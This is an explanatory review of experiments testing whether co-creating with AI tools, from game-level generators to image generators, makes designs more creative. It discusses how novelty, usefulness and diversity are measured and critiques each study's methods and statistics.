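# Does designing with an AI tool make designs more creative? The experimental evidence

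## What is compared, and how a design's creativity is scored

Co-creation means making a design with a computational system that contributes content or suggestions of its own. The system may be an image generator that answers typed requests, a program that proposes changes to a video-game level, or a robot that takes turns with the pen. In *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, in which the person and the system must share a goal and adapt to each other, and the system must supply ideas as well as help carry them out. They class the image generator DALL-E as a tool. The looser definition is more practical here because several of the main experiments with designers used such generators.

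Karimi, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Creativity in Computational Co-Creative Systems*, looked at how developers had judged systems for art, humour, games and robotics, and found that the developers mostly studied the user's experience. But a designer can enjoy a tool and do worse work with it. To find out whether a tool makes designs more creative, an experimenter has to compare designs made with it to designs made some other way.

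The question has no single answer because "more creative" covers several outcomes, and one can improve while another gets worse. The answer also depends on whether a person using the AI is compared with the same person working alone, a person using a search engine, or the AI working without a person.

### Four outcomes

Researchers usually define creativity as a combination of novelty, which is how new or unusual a design is, and usefulness, which is how well it does its job. A blood-drive poster that shows only a purple triangle may be novel, but it will not bring in donors. When people ask whether AI tools make designs more creative, most of them mean the novelty and usefulness of the finished design.

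Variety is the number of different kinds of idea that one person produces. Ten sketches of four-legged chairs have less variety than one sketch each of a chair, a hammock and a swing. Variety matters because of design fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example or an early idea and so explore fewer alternatives. Diversity is how much designs differ across a group of people. Later unaided ability is what a person can do without the tool after having used it.

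Suppose six designers each make a poster for a public library without AI. They choose six different central images: an owl, a ladder, a key, a night train, a whale and a pair of spectacles. Judges who see one poster at a time give them an average of 4 out of 7 for creativity. Six other designers all use the same image generator. Five of them make a poster of a city rising out of a glowing book, and one makes a poster of a tree whose leaves are pages. Judges who also see one poster at a time give these an average of 5. The average creativity score is a point higher with the generator, but the number of central images has dropped from six to two. The generator would therefore help a library that needs one poster, but not a city that wants to hang all six.

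In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated short stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), diversity declined as a larger share of a population worked with the same AI agent.

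*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) distinguishes novelty, atypicality and diversity. Novelty compares a design with what came before it, while atypicality compares it with the other designs in a particular set. Diversity describes the set as a whole. It is easy to infer diversity from one unusual design, but a single odd poster among near-copies makes the set only slightly more diverse.

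Testing whether AI use affects people's later creativity requires a task they do without AI. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked people to think of unusual uses for three everyday objects. Some saw a list of AI-generated uses, some saw a list of AI-generated strategies, and some got no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute, to allow some forgetting, before thinking of uses for a new object without help. Scores from the assisted rounds reflect the person and the AI together, so only the last round can show what the person has gained or lost. Performance with AI and later performance without it can differ. For example, Liu (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, described a rise in creative performance that was only temporary.

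### With AI, compared with what?

The simplest comparison is between people who use the AI tool and people who work alone. It measures the total effect of adding the tool to whatever people already use, so the result depends heavily on what the people working alone are allowed to use. In an advertising experiment by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, people working alone could use their preferred software, typically Photoshop, Figma or Canva, and could search online for stock images and icons. If they had been limited to pencil and paper, the comparison would have favored the AI more and been less informative about ordinary design work. This comparison also doesn't show what about the tool made the difference. It might be the speed, the polish, or simply having pictures to look at.

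Comparing an image generator with image search helps show whether an effect comes from AI or from seeing pictures of any kind. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), one group sketched with no aid, one with Google Image Search and one with an image generator. If both aided groups differ from the unaided group in the same way, the likely cause is seeing pictures. A difference between the two aided groups suggests that something about generated images, or about writing prompts for them, has an effect.

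Random suggestions are a useful control when a system is designed to select good suggestions, because they show whether the selection helps. In *Directed Diversity* (2021), people wrote short messages to encourage exercise after seeing no prompts, random prompts, or prompts that a computer had selected to steer them toward different ideas. Both kinds of prompt made the messages more informative, so the selection did not cause that gain. Only the selected prompts made the messages less repetitive.

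Any gain in creativity from using an AI tool might come from having a partner, whether human or AI. Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, had 62 students think up uses for objects in four-minute chats, once with another person and once with the language model GPT-4, under closely matched instructions. In another session, the students read a fixed list of ideas without a partner, which separates the effect of conversation from the effect of seeing someone else's ideas.

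The hardest baseline to beat is the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish human augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In one experiment they discuss, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, people with AI 69 percent, and the AI alone 73 percent, so there was augmentation but no synergy.

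The same thing could happen with creative work, even though designing a poster has no right answer, unlike spotting a fake review. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), a single AI working alone scored higher for creativity than pairs of people on two of three open-ended tasks. Researchers still seldom compare people working with AI against the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effects of working with generative AI, but could make that comparison for only 171 of them. An "AI alone" condition is also awkward to set up in design, because someone has to write the request and pick which output to submit, so the resulting poster usually involves a little human judgement.

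Some studies don't include a condition in which people design without AI. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) compared posters made with ChatGPT and with HAICo, another AI system. This comparison can show which tool is better, but not whether either is better than using no AI. Boussioux and colleagues measured how similar 73 websites were after students built them with the same AI platform. They had no matching websites built without it, so they could not say how much of the similarity came from the platform and how much from websites looking alike anyway.

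### Who judges, and what they count

Psychologists' standard method for judging creativity is the consensual assessment technique, in which several experts rate each piece on a numerical scale and the researchers average the ratings. The judges should be blind to which designs involved AI, because a judge who knows may mark AI work up or down on principle. Experts are costly, and the people a design has to please are not always experts.

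Fu and colleagues used two groups of blind judges: five members of the organisation that the advertisements promoted (the clients) and 155 online volunteers. Both groups rated creativity by agreeing or disagreeing that a design was creative. To rate usefulness, the clients answered "In a social media ad campaign, how well will this ad perform?", while the volunteers said whether they would click on the advertisement. Both measures are called usefulness, although the clients were predicting how other people would respond and the volunteers were answering for themselves. Each client rated all 105 designs and each volunteer only ten, so a client had far more chance to notice when an idea recurred.

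Crowd ratings are cheap and plentiful, but noisy. Hemmatian and colleagues collected a median of six ratings for each idea from 226 online workers. Some workers were strict and others lenient, typically by about half a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for this. On the fixed lists of ideas, the crowd's scores correlated at 0.54 with those of two researchers, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations*, distracted judges gave higher novelty scores than undistracted ones, but not higher usefulness scores, so crowd workers who rate designs while distracted may overrate their novelty.

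Before relying on an average score, researchers check whether the judges agree. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces rather than from disagreement or chance. In *The power of emojis*, two assistants scored advertising slogans for a vegetarian burger meal. The intraclass correlation for novelty was 0.38 for a single assistant and 0.57 for the average of the two. The researchers considered this acceptable, but over 40 percent of the variation in the averaged scores still came from disagreement or chance. This noise doesn't necessarily favour either condition, but it makes a real difference between them harder to detect, and adding judges reduces it.

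Counting avoids some of these disputes. In the sketching experiment with image search, the researchers showed everyone an example design and measured fixation by counting how many of its 14 notable features reappeared in each sketch. They also counted each person's sketches (fluency) and the different types among them (variety), and scored originality by how rarely other participants came up with the same type. Someone still has to decide whether two sketches are of the same type, and a rare type isn't necessarily a good one.

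A computer can measure how diverse a set of designs is. A model turns each story or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program calculates how closely the lists match. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its condition. Boussioux and colleagues did something similar with pictures of web pages, but cautioned that they had not yet checked the scores against human judgements of similarity.

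### Why a "creativity" rating may mostly measure novelty

Many studies ask judges for one overall creativity score, which by the definition should reflect both novelty and usefulness. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) tested whether it does. They had 121 people rate ideas for novelty and usefulness, then for creativity, and calculated how much weight each person gave novelty and usefulness when scoring creativity. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average weight was 0.48 for novelty and 0.08 for usefulness. For real urban planning proposals, it was 0.38 and 0.24. Usefulness counted for more in the real-world proposals, but still less than novelty.

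Those were ideas and proposals, not finished designs, but Lloyd-Cox and colleagues cite earlier studies in which novelty also mattered most for advertisements and product designs. *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?* (Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues, 2015) found that usefulness predicted creativity scores only among highly novel ideas.

An AI tool that makes advertisements stranger but no more effective can still raise their creativity ratings, and a reader who sees only the overall score will think the advertisements are better. Scoring novelty and usefulness separately prevents this mistake. For example, three of the sample posters in *Exploration vs. Fixation* about spending less time on phones had the same usefulness score of 3.8, but their novelty scores were 2.0, 2.4 and 4.8.

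Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the definition supplies no scoring rule, which makes it hard to combine the scores for novelty and usefulness. Suppose one design scores 7 for novelty and 1 for usefulness, and another scores 4 for both. Averaging gives both designs a 4. Multiplying, as the researchers did with the burger slogans, gives the first design 7 and the second 16.

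### Experimental and statistical terms

In a between-subjects design, each person works in only one condition. Doshi and Hauser's 293 writers wrote either with or without access to AI ideas. Random assignment means that chance decides who goes in which group. This prevents any systematic difference in talent or eagerness between the groups, although in a small study one group may still get more talented or eager people by luck.

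In a within-subjects experiment, each person works in every condition, one after another. Comparing each designer's work across conditions removes much of the noise from differences in talent. But the order may matter, since people learn, tire and remember. Counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with the AI and half start alone, evens out the effects of ordinary practice and fatigue. It does not fully remove order effects if the AI session changes later work differently than the solo session does.

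An effect size expresses the difference between average scores in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If AI raises ratings by half a point and the standard deviation is one point, the effect size is 0.5. Researchers write it as d, or as g when they correct for small-sample bias. Effect sizes let readers compare studies that used different scales, but a client would not value an effect of 0.5 on novelty and one of 0.5 on speed equally.

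The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new samples. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and such intervals contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Hemmatian and colleagues estimated that originality was 0.11 points lower with GPT-4 than with a human partner, with a standard error of 0.13 and an interval from −0.37 to +0.16. These data are consistent with a modest disadvantage for the AI partner, no difference or a slight advantage, but they fit poorly with a gap of half a point.

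Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if there were no true effect, a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 80 percent power misses such an effect one time in five, and many small studies miss it far more often. When a small study reports no significant difference between designing with AI and designing alone, the tool may have had no effect, or the study may have had too few designers to detect one.

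## Tests of computational design partners before image generators

Before 2022, few designers could get a picture by typing a request, and researchers who wanted to study co-creation usually had to build the computational partner themselves. Many of these partners made game levels. Current AI systems can do far more, but the evaluations of these early programs are still useful, partly because they show the evidence behind early claims about creativity, and partly because one group found a good way to separate the effect of a clever tool from the effect of having any tool. None of the experiments with designers had a true control condition in which the designers worked alone.

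### Sentient Sketchbook

*Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* (Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos, 2014) defines mixed-initiative co-creation as a person and a computer interacting to make something, with both contributing proactively, though not necessarily equally. This excludes a spell-checker, which contributes nothing of its own, and a generator that builds a whole game level from a few settings, because the person has no part in the building. Mixed-initiative co-creativity is the stronger idea that working this way makes people more creative, as well as saving them effort.

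Their example was Sentient Sketchbook, a program for designing strategy-game maps. The user paints a grid of tiles, marking each as open ground, an obstacle, a player's base or a resource. As the user works, the program displays up to twelve alternative maps at the edge of the screen, and the user can click on one to replace the current map. The alternatives come from a genetic algorithm, which makes altered copies of the user's map, scores them, breeds new maps from the best and repeats. Six come from searches for better maps, each using a different measure of quality, and six from searches for maps that look different from the user's. The program shows only playable maps, in which a path connects all the bases and resources. Each search is short, so the alternatives still look familiar.

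Yannakakis and colleagues concluded that tools like this one "foster human creativity". They based this claim on lateral thinking, the idea that people solve hard problems by leaving their habitual line of thought, often because something foreign interrupts it. An unexpected map could interrupt a designer in this way, and the designer's response then changes what the program searches for next.

To test this, they sent the program to five acquaintances in the game industry, who used it for about a week. The designers took up suggestions in 15 of 24 sessions. The designers then reviewed step-by-step records of seven sessions on small maps, skipping their own, and tagged the steps that seemed to change the direction of the design. Of the 134 steps, 28 were tagged by at least two designers. A suggestion had replaced the map in only six steps, but four of those (67 percent) were among the 28,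 compared with 19 percent of the other steps.

The evaluation therefore measured turning points in the process. Nobody rated the finished maps, and a turning point can make a map worse. Four of the six suggestions also came from one session. The taggers could usually recognise a suggestion, because it tended to change many tiles at once and break the symmetry that human designers like. But they also tagged some single-tile steps, such as placing a base, so they weren't simply rewarding big changes.

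Yannakakis and colleagues acknowledged that they had no control experiment. They argued that one might show whether the suggestions were useful but not necessarily whether they fostered creativity, and that the creative process matters more than the final map. But a claim about process also needs a comparison with a group that drew maps alone. Some sessions without suggestions also had steps that several designers tagged, so people clearly reach turning points unaided, and there is no way to tell whether the program added any.

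### Morai Maker

Morai Maker is an editor for game levels in the style of *Super Mario Bros.* The person adds pieces and presses "End Turn". The AI partner then adds its own, which the person can keep or delete. *Co-Creative Level Design via Machine Learning* (Guzdial, Liao and Riedl, 2018) reported a first user study. *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Liao and colleagues, 2019) described that study more fully and added a study of professional and hobbyist designers.

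The first study had 91 participants, mostly students, and the researchers analysed data from 84 of them. Each person made two levels, each with a different AI partner. The three partners were adapted from existing level generators and differed mainly in how much of the level they took into account: a block of two by two tiles, a stretch sixteen tiles wide, or almost all of it. The researchers varied which two partners people worked with, the order of the partners, and whether people made an above-ground or underground level first, which gave twelve combinations with seven people in each. Afterwards people ranked their two partners on six questions, including which was more fun, which was more frustrating and which led to the most surprising and valuable ideas.

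No partner clearly won, as only three of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant and about one would be expected by chance. Order had no detectable effect on the rankings, although that doesn't rule out every order effect. On average, people deleted 60 percent of what the partners added. The seven people left out of the analysis had not used one or both partners, which is the closest the study came to having people work alone. But they had chosen to ignore the AI and spent their time playing their own levels.

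For the follow-up, Guzdial and colleagues built an AI partner that learned from whether designers kept its additions. Fourteen designers with published games each made two levels with it, and the AI carried what it learned from the first level into the second. Nine designers found the second session more fun, and nine said the AI helped more in it. The AI's learning could explain this, but so could the designers' growing familiarity with the editor, because everyone used the less-trained AI first. The researchers pointed out that people in the earlier study had favoured their second session less often, but those people were mostly students using different partners.

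Nine designers said they would rather use the editor with the AI, two preferred to use it without, and three had no preference. One said that using the AI was "more fun than facing an empty level by myself". Nobody in either study had to make a level without an AI partner, so this designer was comparing the AI with an imagined session. Guzdial and colleagues published sample levels from both studies but did not have anyone score the finished levels for novelty or usefulness.

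In *Towards AI as a Creative Colleague in Game Level Design*, Larsson, Font and Alvarez (2022) used a program to measure finished work. Eight people designed dungeon rooms with three versions of a tool, each giving the AI more control than the last. The designers' share of the tiles fell from 86 percent to 49 and then 32 percent, and the average symmetry score fell from 0.43 with the least controlling version to 0.35 with the other two. A less symmetrical room isn't necessarily more creative, however. Half the designers preferred the version that gave them the most control.

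### Random suggestions as a placebo

Designers may say that a tool gave them new ideas because its suggestions were well chosen. They may also say so because they enjoyed trying something new, expected the computer to help, or benefited from seeing any maps at all. Drug trials face a similar problem because patients often feel better after taking any pill, and researchers deal with it by giving some patients a placebo.

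Walton, Rahat and Stovold (2020) applied the same logic to level design in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Procedural Level Design Tools*, although they called their comparison group a control rather than a placebo group. They had found that most papers on level generators included no user study, and that the user studies in the rest had no control group.

Participants had to create five levels for a simple dungeon game on a grid of 12 by 12 tiles. Each person first drew one level by hand. The program described it with 31 measurements, such as the length of the path to the exit, the number of corridors and the share of tiles with enemies. A genetic algorithm then evolved maps with similar measurements and displayed eight of them. The person could edit any map, mark it as liked, or keep it as one of the five. Liked and kept maps became further targets for the next round of suggestions, so the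 tool adapted without the designer having to adjust any settings. In the control group, the program generated the maps at random.

Of the 24 participants, 14 got adaptive suggestions and 10 got random ones. Each participant used only one tool, so experience with one could not affect their work with the other. The two groups reported similar experience with level design, averaging just over 2 on a five-point scale.

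"Triple-blind" refers to three roles:

- The participants did not know which kind of suggestions they were getting. They knew only that they were using "a computer assisted tool" in a study of how people design levels.
- The researchers running the study did not know either, because the program chose the condition from each participant's ID.
- The researchers analysing the written answers sorted them into themes before linking them to the two groups.

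The same small team ran the study and analysed the results. Keeping the analysts blind to group mattered because they had to make judgements such as whether a vague comment meant that the tool had changed someone's approach. An analyst who knew that the comment came from the adaptive group might have been more likely to decide that it did.

The only statistically significant differences were in editing. People with adaptive suggestions made an average of 14.8 edits to the maps they kept, compared with 4.1 in the random group. For liked maps, the averages were 13.0 and 2.8. These figures come from 19 people, because another five failed to upload their logs correctly. The reported p-values are below 0.01, but the published averages and standard deviations give p-values of about 0.05 if each person counts once, so the researchers probably treated each map as a separate observation.

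It is also unclear whether more editing is good. Walton and colleagues first took it as a sign that the adaptive suggestions were poor and needed fixing. After reading the written answers, they decided it showed greater engagement. That is plausible, since people in the adaptive group wrote more about the suggestions, and more of them said they wanted to reward players for exploring (8 of 14, compared with 3 of 10).

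Other answers were less favourable or too few to be conclusive. Half of the adaptive group said the tool had affected their approach, compared with two of the ten people in the random group. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the kind of suggestion made no difference. When asked how challenging the task was, three people in the random group and two in the adaptive group called the tool helpful.

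Walton and colleagues concluded that their tool supports designers and is more effective than random suggestions. The results tentatively support this conclusion for engagement. They don't show that the adaptive tool led to more creative levels, because the researchers published pictures of the finished levels but didn't have anyone score them.

The random suggestions worked as a placebo because they kept everything except the adaptation. Both groups used the same screen, saw eight maps at a time and had the same reason to think a computer was helping. Two people in the random group described the tool as learning from their designs, which it could not do. If Walton and colleagues had tested only the adaptive tool, they might have taken comments like these as evidence that the adaptation worked.

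But a random map, unlike a sugar pill, may contain something useful to a designer. Yannakakis and colleagues had cited a principle of lateral thinking that random stimuli help people break out of habits. The comparison therefore can't show whether either kind of suggestion is better than none. Every participant could also start a new level from scratch on a blank canvas, but the logs recorded only three cases of this.

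The same group later ran a much larger test, reported in *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024). They put a car-design game online and recorded 808 sessions. Players tried to design a virtual car that would travel as far as possible, while a genetic algorithm worked on the same problem. Players could also open galleries of earlier designs. Some galleries used MAP-Elites, a method that sorts designs by a feature such as wheel size and keeps the best of each type. Another showed designs picked at random.

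Distance is an objective measure of usefulness, and few of these studies had one. Among people who took an active part, those who opened at least one MAP-Elites gallery improved on the best starting design by an average of 373 percent, compared with 197 percent for those who opened none. But people chose whether to look, and those who did spent more than twice as long on the task. In a smaller laboratory study, 12 engineering students compared a MAP-Elites gallery with a random one without knowing which was which. Five thought the random gallery was better overall, four preferred MAP-Elites and three were divided. The researchers found no convincing evidence that MAP-Elites galleries helped the design process more than random ones.

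In *Can AI make us more creative* (2025), Swansea University's announcement of the published study, Walton said people responded best to varied galleries that included bad ideas, and that this variety prevented early fixation. The main measures in the 2024 manuscript were time spent, designs selected and distance travelled, none of which measures fixation directly.

### A partner that communicates

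Walton and colleagues changed the suggestions and kept the interface the same. Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*, varied the interface instead. They had 38 people sketch designs with two versions of Creative PenPal, a simulated AI partner that supplied sketches for inspiration. Both versions had the same ability to supply sketches. Some sketches were random picks from a prepared collection, but when people asked for something that looked like their own drawing, a hidden researcher chose the closest match.

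In the basic version, people asked for sketches by pressing buttons. The communicating version added an animated pencil that introduced itself in a recorded voice, asked whether people liked each sketch, and looked happy or sad depending on the answer. Everyone used both versions, and half started with each.

On a standard questionnaire about support for creativity, the communicating version scored 81 out of 100 and the basic version 73. Of the questionnaire's six factors, only collaboration differed significantly between the versions; exploration and expressiveness, which are closer to creativity, did not. In interviews, though, 27 people said they were satisfied with the design they had made with the communicating version, and most considered it the more creative one. The participants did not know that the two versions had equal ability, as Rezwana and Maher note in *Identifying Ethical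 Issues in AI Partners in Human-AI Co-Creation* (2022). One believed that the communicating version used feedback to "change the images that it gave you".

The designs might really have been better, for example because people paid more attention when a voice addressed them, but we can't tell because no outside judge assessed them. Each version also seems to have had its own task, a chair for gamers in the basic version and a shopping cart for the elderly in the communicating one, so some people may have been happier with their cart than with their chair. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on designers' own ratings when testing whether a tool makes their work more creative, because a friendlier interface may raise those ratings even if the suggestions are no better.

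### Did researchers measure designs or experiences?

The summary table in the 2018 review by Karimi and colleagues covers six systems, and none of its measures is the novelty or overall creativity of a finished piece. The table lists the product as evaluated for all six, but the measures are mostly usability, engagement, usefulness and efficiency. Karimi and colleagues noted that the developers of Drawing Apprentice, a program that draws with its user, had not evaluated the creativity of the finished drawings. The questions about 3Buddy, a level-design tool, were mainly about ease of use. The evidence for Shimon, a robot musician, included the audience's reaction and the number of views of a video of the performance.

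The review also describes experts as judging the creativity of the levels made with Sentient Sketchbook. In the original study, the experts instead tagged steps in the design process, and Yannakakis and colleagues defended their decision not to evaluate the final maps. With this error corrected, the review's examples support its finding that developers mostly studied the user's experience.

One of the six systems, Cahoots, which suggested funny images during online chats, was compared with ordinary text messaging without AI. But the participants were pairs of people joking with each other, and they rated their own conversations.

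## Thirty-six people design advertisements with and without AI

In the advertising experiment by Fu and colleagues, every participant designed both with and without AI, and other people judged the finished advertisements. The experiments with game levels had neither feature. The task was also closer to ordinary design work, because the advertisements were for a real client.

### The brief and the two sessions

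Fu and colleagues recruited participants at the University of Washington through flyers, email lists and messages on Slack and Discord. Of the 170 people who filled in a screening survey, 36 took part. All had done some graphic design, but most were students or recent graduates, and 34 were under 30. Half described their design experience as minimal or beginner level, and nine described it as advanced or expert.

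The client was the university's Digital Youth Lab, a research group that had just launched a website. Participants had to make a square social media advertisement telling students and parents about the lab's research and how to take part. It had to include the lab's name, a logo and the line "Explore new studies and participation opportunities". Participants read a short description of the lab and saw sample advertisements on another topic. They were paid $40, and the makers of the best three designs would get $40 more.

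Each participant did one session with AI and one without, and a randomly chosen half started with AI. In each session, they had 25 minutes to make one or two advertisements and then took some short tests. They rested for one to three minutes between sessions. In the AI session, they used ChatGPT, which generated images with DALL-E 3, and they could use other software to correct garbled lettering or cut out parts of an image. In the session without AI, they used their usual design software and could search for stock images.

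People worked from the same brief in both sessions, so they began the second already knowing the client and with at least one idea they could reuse. This could bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction.

People made about as many advertisements with AI as without it, though the limit of two designs left little room for a difference. After removing five advertisements that broke the rules, Fu and colleagues had 53 made with AI and 52 made without, about one and a half per person in each condition.

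### Five clients and 155 volunteers

The five clients were an associate professor and four graduate students from the lab, all with design backgrounds. They rated all 105 advertisements in random order without knowing which involved AI, taking 45 to 75 minutes, or roughly 25 to 45 seconds per advertisement. That is quick for an expert judgement, but longer than most people spend on an advertisement in their feed.

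These clients may have known something about the study's aims, even though they did not know how each advertisement had been made. The website of ConnectedLib, a research project, lists one of the lab's directors as a professor in the university's Information School, where six of the ten authors also work.

The 155 volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in research without pay. They were aged 9 to 64, and 60 percent lived outside the United States. Each rated ten randomly chosen advertisements, so each advertisement got about 15 volunteer ratings. The volunteers and the clients rated creativity, visual appeal, usefulness and unconventionality. They rated unconventionality by agreeing or disagreeing that an advertisement was "weird". The clients also rated how well the advertisements represented their lab.

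### The estimated effects of AI

Raters differ in strictness, designers differ in skill, and one person's two advertisements can differ in quality. Fu and colleagues accounted for these differences with a mixed model, which estimates the effect of AI after making a separate adjustment for each rater, designer and advertisement. The model also treats five ratings of one advertisement as less informative than ratings of five different advertisements.

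The table shows the estimated effect of AI on each outcome. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.81 (0.45 to 1.16) | 0.90 (0.61 to 1.19) |
| Unconventionality | 1.30 (0.92 to 1.68) | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.87) |
| Visual appeal | 0.26 (−0.10 to 0.62) | 0.45 (0.18 to 0.72) |
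| Usefulness | 0.02 (−0.30 to 0.34) | 0.00 (−0.22 to 0.22) |
| Fit with the client's brand | −0.19 (−0.59 to 0.21) | not asked |

The model's estimate of 0.81 for creativity is probably not in points on the seven-point scale. An earlier preprint of the paper (Fu, 2024) gives the clients' plain averages. For creativity, these were 3.91 with AI and 3.46 without, a gap of 0.45. For unconventionality, they were 4.26 and 3.46, a gap of 0.81, compared with the model's estimate of 1.30. Every client rated every advertisement, and designers made almost equal numbers in each condition, so a model using scale points should have produced estimates close to these gaps.

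The paper does not state the units of the 0.81 estimate, but they are most likely log-odds, which models for ordered ratings often use. If so, using AI slightly more than doubled the odds of a higher creativity rating. The plain averages are easier to interpret. On average, the clients' creativity ratings rose by a little under half a point, or about a third of a standard deviation.

If AI made the advertisements more useful, the gain was very likely smaller than the gain in creativity. In both groups, the entire interval for usefulness is below the interval for creativity. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, though, because the model assumes that AI has the same effect on every designer, and there were only 36 designers.

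The model also has no term for whether an advertisement came from the first or second session, and Fu and colleagues report no other analysis of order. Readers therefore can't tell whether the effect was the same for people who started with AI and people who started without it.

### Where clients and volunteers differed

The two groups agreed on the main result, even though the clients knew the lab and had design training, while most of the volunteers had probably never heard of it. This shows that the result does not depend on one panel of judges. But both groups rated the same 105 advertisements, so another 36 designers might still produce a different result.

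Fu and colleagues emphasise that volunteers, but not clients, found the AI-supported advertisements more visually appealing, though the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. The estimates were 0.45 for volunteers and 0.26 for clients, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18, so the gap could easily be chance. The clients may have liked the look of the AI advertisements nearly as much as the volunteers did.

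The evidence of a difference between clients and volunteers is better for unconventionality, where the clients' estimate was about twice the volunteers'. The clients' design training may have helped them notice more odd details, or seeing all 105 advertisements may have given them a clearer idea of what was normal. The volunteers may also have been less consistent with one another, which can shrink an estimate in this kind of model.

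### The designers' own choice

At the end, each participant picked the best of their own advertisements. Seventeen chose one made with AI and 19 chose one made without it. With only 36 choices, the true share preferring their AI work could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds, but the choices show no sign of the strong preference that the judges' creativity ratings might suggest.

Nobody told the participants what "best" meant. Some may have chosen the advertisement they thought would work, in which case their even split matches the usefulness ratings. Others may have favoured the one they had contributed more to. The designers did not provide the creativity ratings, so a bias towards their own AI-supported work can't explain why those ratings were higher.

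### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

In the 2024 preprint, released before the volunteers had rated anything, Fu compared the two conditions with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs up scores and checks whether one condition tends to score higher. The mixed model is the better analysis because it accounts for the same people having made or rated several of the advertisements, which the Wilcoxon test does not. Both methods showed higher creativity and unconventionality and no significant change in usefulness, so the main finding does not depend on the method.

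The published version also describes the participants more modestly. The preprint's title refers to "Designers' Creative Thinking", while the published title refers to "Novice Designers". The judges are called experts in the preprint and clients in the published version.

According to the preprint, the researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance. They had planned to test whether AI affected skilled and less skilled designers differently. They dropped this test because too few participants were highly skilled, the survey question about skill was vague, and skill appeared to make no difference to usefulness. The statistics reported for the effect of skill on usefulness match those for the effect of AI on usefulness to three decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

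They compared people with and without experience of AI design tools, and native and non-native English speakers, instead of comparing people by skill. The preprint calls these comparisons exploratory. The published paper drops that label and does not mention preregistration, so someone who reads only that version would not know that the comparisons replaced a different plan.

### What "more creative but no more useful" means

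Judges found the advertisements designed with AI more creative but no more useful, which may seem odd if creativity requires both novelty and usefulness. This is probably because people rating an advertisement's creativity tend to give more weight to novelty than to usefulness, as earlier studies cited by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues found. Fu and colleagues call their result a "decoupling" of novelty and usefulness, and warn against assuming that AI leads to better design.

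A more favourable reading is that the advertisements were more unusual with no apparent loss of usefulness, on average. Ratings of novelty and usefulness are often negatively correlated, as Lloyd-Cox and colleagues point out, so one might have expected stranger advertisements to be less useful. This result might please a client who wants to stand out, but it would not help one who only wants more people to visit the website.

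The unconventionality score is a poor measure of novelty, because a design can be weird by mistake. One client complained of a face that was "a bit too uncanny valley", and another comment mentioned a strange artifact beside some text. Faults like these would raise the score just as a fresh idea would. The creativity ratings are better evidence of novelty, since few people would call a garbled image creative.

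The clients' comments also suggest why usefulness did not change. They liked the bright colours and striking compositions, and one guessed that such images would be more noticeable in a brief advertisement. But they found some AI-supported designs too busy, with lettering they could not read. The gain in attention and the loss of clarity may have cancelled out. Only five people left the optional comments, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the result may not hold for newer image generators, which handle lettering much better than DALL-E 3 did.

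The advertisements made without AI also had weaknesses. One client was tired of stock pictures of white human hands with white robot hands.

It may also have been hard for any design to score much higher on usefulness. Every advertisement promoted the same website with the same line of text. The volunteers said whether they would click, but many lived far from the university or had no interest in youth research, so the subject probably mattered more to them than the design.

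### Ratings compared with real clicks

Actual clicks would be a better test of usefulness. In the preprint, Fu announced a follow-up that would run the advertisements on social media and count clicks, but the published paper contains no click data.

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) counted clicks on other advertisements, using data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites and offers advertisers a free image generator. People clicked on 0.76 percent of the AI-generated advertisements they saw and 0.65 percent of the human-made ones. But advertisers choose when to use AI, and they might use it more for products that attract clicks anyway.

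To deal with this, the researchers compared "sibling" advertisements, which the same company had created on the same day for the same campaign, some with AI images and some without. Among 4,633 of these, the ones with AI images performed about as well as the ones with human-made images. This fits the ratings in the student experiment, although the setting was very different, since advertisers picked from several generated images and used them unaltered.

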